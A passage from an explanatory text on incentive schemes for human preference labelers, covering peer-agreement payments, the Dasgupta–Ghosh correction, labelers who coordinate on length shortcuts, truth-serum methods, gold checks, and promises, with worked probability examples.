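$$\frac{1}{2} + 0.18\,\eta_1\eta_2$$

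Reading every pair raises a labeler's chance of matching the other labeler from 50 to 68 percent if the other is careful, but the chance stays at 50 percent if the other guesses.

Suppose the bonus is 10 cents and reading a pair takes 1 cent's worth of time. Reading raises the expected bonus by 1.8 cents times the share of pairs that the other labeler reads, so it is worthwhile only if that share is above 56 percent. With this bonus, a labeler who cares only about money will take more care when they expect others to, just as a conditional cooperator would. Labelers will all read if they expect each other to read, but they will all guess if they expect guessing, because nobody can gain by reading alone.

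Labelers can do even better by agreeing without reading. If both always click the left answer, they match every time. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, designed a payment that removes this temptation. It subtracts the agreement one would expect from two labelers' overall habits:

$$R = A - \big[\bar{x}\,\bar{y} + (1-\bar{x})(1-\bar{y})\big]$$

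A is 1 if the two labelers chose the same answer on the pair they both labeled and 0 if they didn't. The averages x̄ and ȳ measure how often each labeler chose the left answer on other pairs, using a different set of pairs for each labeler. The developer multiplies R by an amount large enough to compensate for the effort of reading.

If both labelers always click left, A and the bracket are both 1, so they earn nothing. If they flip coins, they match half the time and the bracket averages one half, so they earn nothing on average. If both read carefully and software shuffles the positions of the answers, they earn 0.68 − 0.5, or 0.18. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that if labelers treat all their items alike, no equilibrium pays them more than the one in which everyone makes full effort and reports truthfully. Reversing every answer would pay the same if everybody did it, but Dasgupta and Ghosh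 consider this unlikely in practice.

Universal guessing remains an equilibrium, because reading earns nothing if nobody else reads. Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest including some trusted raters who always judge carefully. The other labelers don't need to know who the trusted raters are, and in theory even a tiny share of them rules out universal guessing. In practice the bonus must also cover the effort of reading. If reading takes 1 cent's worth of time and all the other raters are careful, a bonus multiplier of about 6 cents is enough. If only one rater in 20 is careful, the multiplier must be about $1.10.

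### When a shared shortcut pays more than reading

Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that a labeler who makes no effort gives labels unrelated to the item. A labeler who just chooses the longer response breaks this assumption, because length is a property of the item that both labelers can see at a glance.

If two labelers always choose the longer answer, they match on every shared pair. Because the positions are shuffled, each still clicks left about half the time, so the bracketed term is about 0.5. Each earns about 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, nearly three times what careful readers earn. They don't have to communicate, because the same shortcut may occur to both.

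Whether careful reading or choosing by length pays better depends on how many other labelers choose by length. Suppose that length is unrelated to quality, a share s of the other labelers choose by length, and the rest read carefully. On average, careful reading earns 0.18(1 − s) and choosing by length earns 0.5s. Choosing by length therefore pays more once s is above about 26 percent, even before counting the time it saves. Trusted raters would have to make up nearly three quarters of the pool for careful reading to pay more.

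The developer can stop rewarding a shortcut it knows about, such as always choosing the longer answer, by recording each choice as "longer" or "shorter" instead of "left" or "right". A labeler who takes this shortcut then gives the same report every time and earns nothing. If the better answer is also the longer one in 60 percent of pairs, careful readers still earn about 0.17. The method works only for the feature the developer records, so labelers could still coordinate on formatting, flattery or a confident tone.

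### Asking people to predict their peers

Another approach, Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, pays people based on both their own answer and their prediction of how everyone else will answer. Dasgupta and Ghosh explain that truthful reporting is the best-paid equilibrium, but that the proof requires a very large number of people to answer each question. Preference datasets, however, often have only one label per pair. A later version works with small groups, but people can earn the maximum by all giving the same fixed answer.

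*But You Promised* (Elmalech and Grosz, 2017) adds two practical objections. Workers often have little idea what their peers think, and people tend to maximize their pay less consistently than the theory assumes.

Asking workers about their peers' answers may help even if workers don't behave as the theory assumes. In Shaw, Horton and Chen's experiment, the two payment schemes that worked both made crowd workers think about their peers' answers. Perhaps they worked because it is hard to predict how others will describe something without looking at it. But better performance on that task doesn't show whether people with unusual tastes would report them sincerely, and a preference dataset depends on sincere reports.

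### What checks cost honest labelers

Agreement pay gives people with minority views a reason to hide them. Suppose a labeler prefers the single sentence of sleep advice, and 80 percent of the others choose the plan. Reporting the sentence matches another labeler 20 percent of the time, while reporting the plan matches 80 percent of the time. With a 10-cent bonus for matching, the labeler earns an average of 6 cents less by answering honestly. For this reason, Elmalech and Grosz warn against agreement pay for questions of taste.

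Dasgupta and Ghosh's correction doesn't help this labeler. If the labeler is in the minority on most pairs, each honest report earns about −0.3 and each report of the majority view earns about 0.3. Their method is meant for questions with a true answer that careful people are more likely than not to find. On questions of taste, it could raise measured agreement while erasing the differences the developer wanted to learn about.

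Expert checks can have the same effect. If a labeler prefers the sentence with probability 0.8 and the expert prefers the plan with probability 0.8, c is −0.36. A labeler who reads every such pair agrees with the expert 32 percent of the time, while one who guesses agrees 50 percent of the time, so paying labelers for agreeing with the expert would reward this labeler for not reading.

Repeated pairs penalize indecision, though not unusual tastes. A fully careful labeler who chooses the same answer again only 68 percent of the time would almost never reach 34 matches out of 40. Bad luck also affects labelers with firm opinions. If 500 of them each examine 95 percent of their pairs, about 12 will miss the bonus in each round of checks.

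Checks also add paid work. For a labeler who judges 1,000 pairs a week, 40 repeated pairs add 4 percent to the work, and 220 add 22 percent. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite a rule of thumb from research on estimation tasks, which sets the number of gold questions at the square root of the number of labels, or about 32 for 1,000 labels. Their own schedule, with frequent checks early and fewer later, needs 11 in the first 100 items instead of 20. But a developer can't reuse visible gold questions for long, since workers know which items were tests and can share them.

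Asking for a promise leaves labelers free to give any answer. Elmalech and Grosz paid Mechanical Turk workers 20 cents to choose the most natural-looking of 20 pictures of artificial grass, and told them to look at all 20 first. Only 49 percent of workers who made no promise did so. Of those who first recorded themselves promising to follow the instructions, 70 percent did, as did 68 percent of those who listened to the promise and clicked to agree. Ticking a box beside a written promise had no significant effect, nor did making workers wait three minutes before they could submit.

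Each group had only about 50 people, and Elmalech and Grosz warn that the effect might fade if workers had to promise all the time. The truth-telling oath in Jacquemet and colleagues' experiment reduced shirking only slightly, so the wording or the act of speaking may matter. Elmalech and Grosz could also measure care directly, because workers had to open each picture separately. A developer can't check this way whether a labeler read both answers if they are already on the screen.
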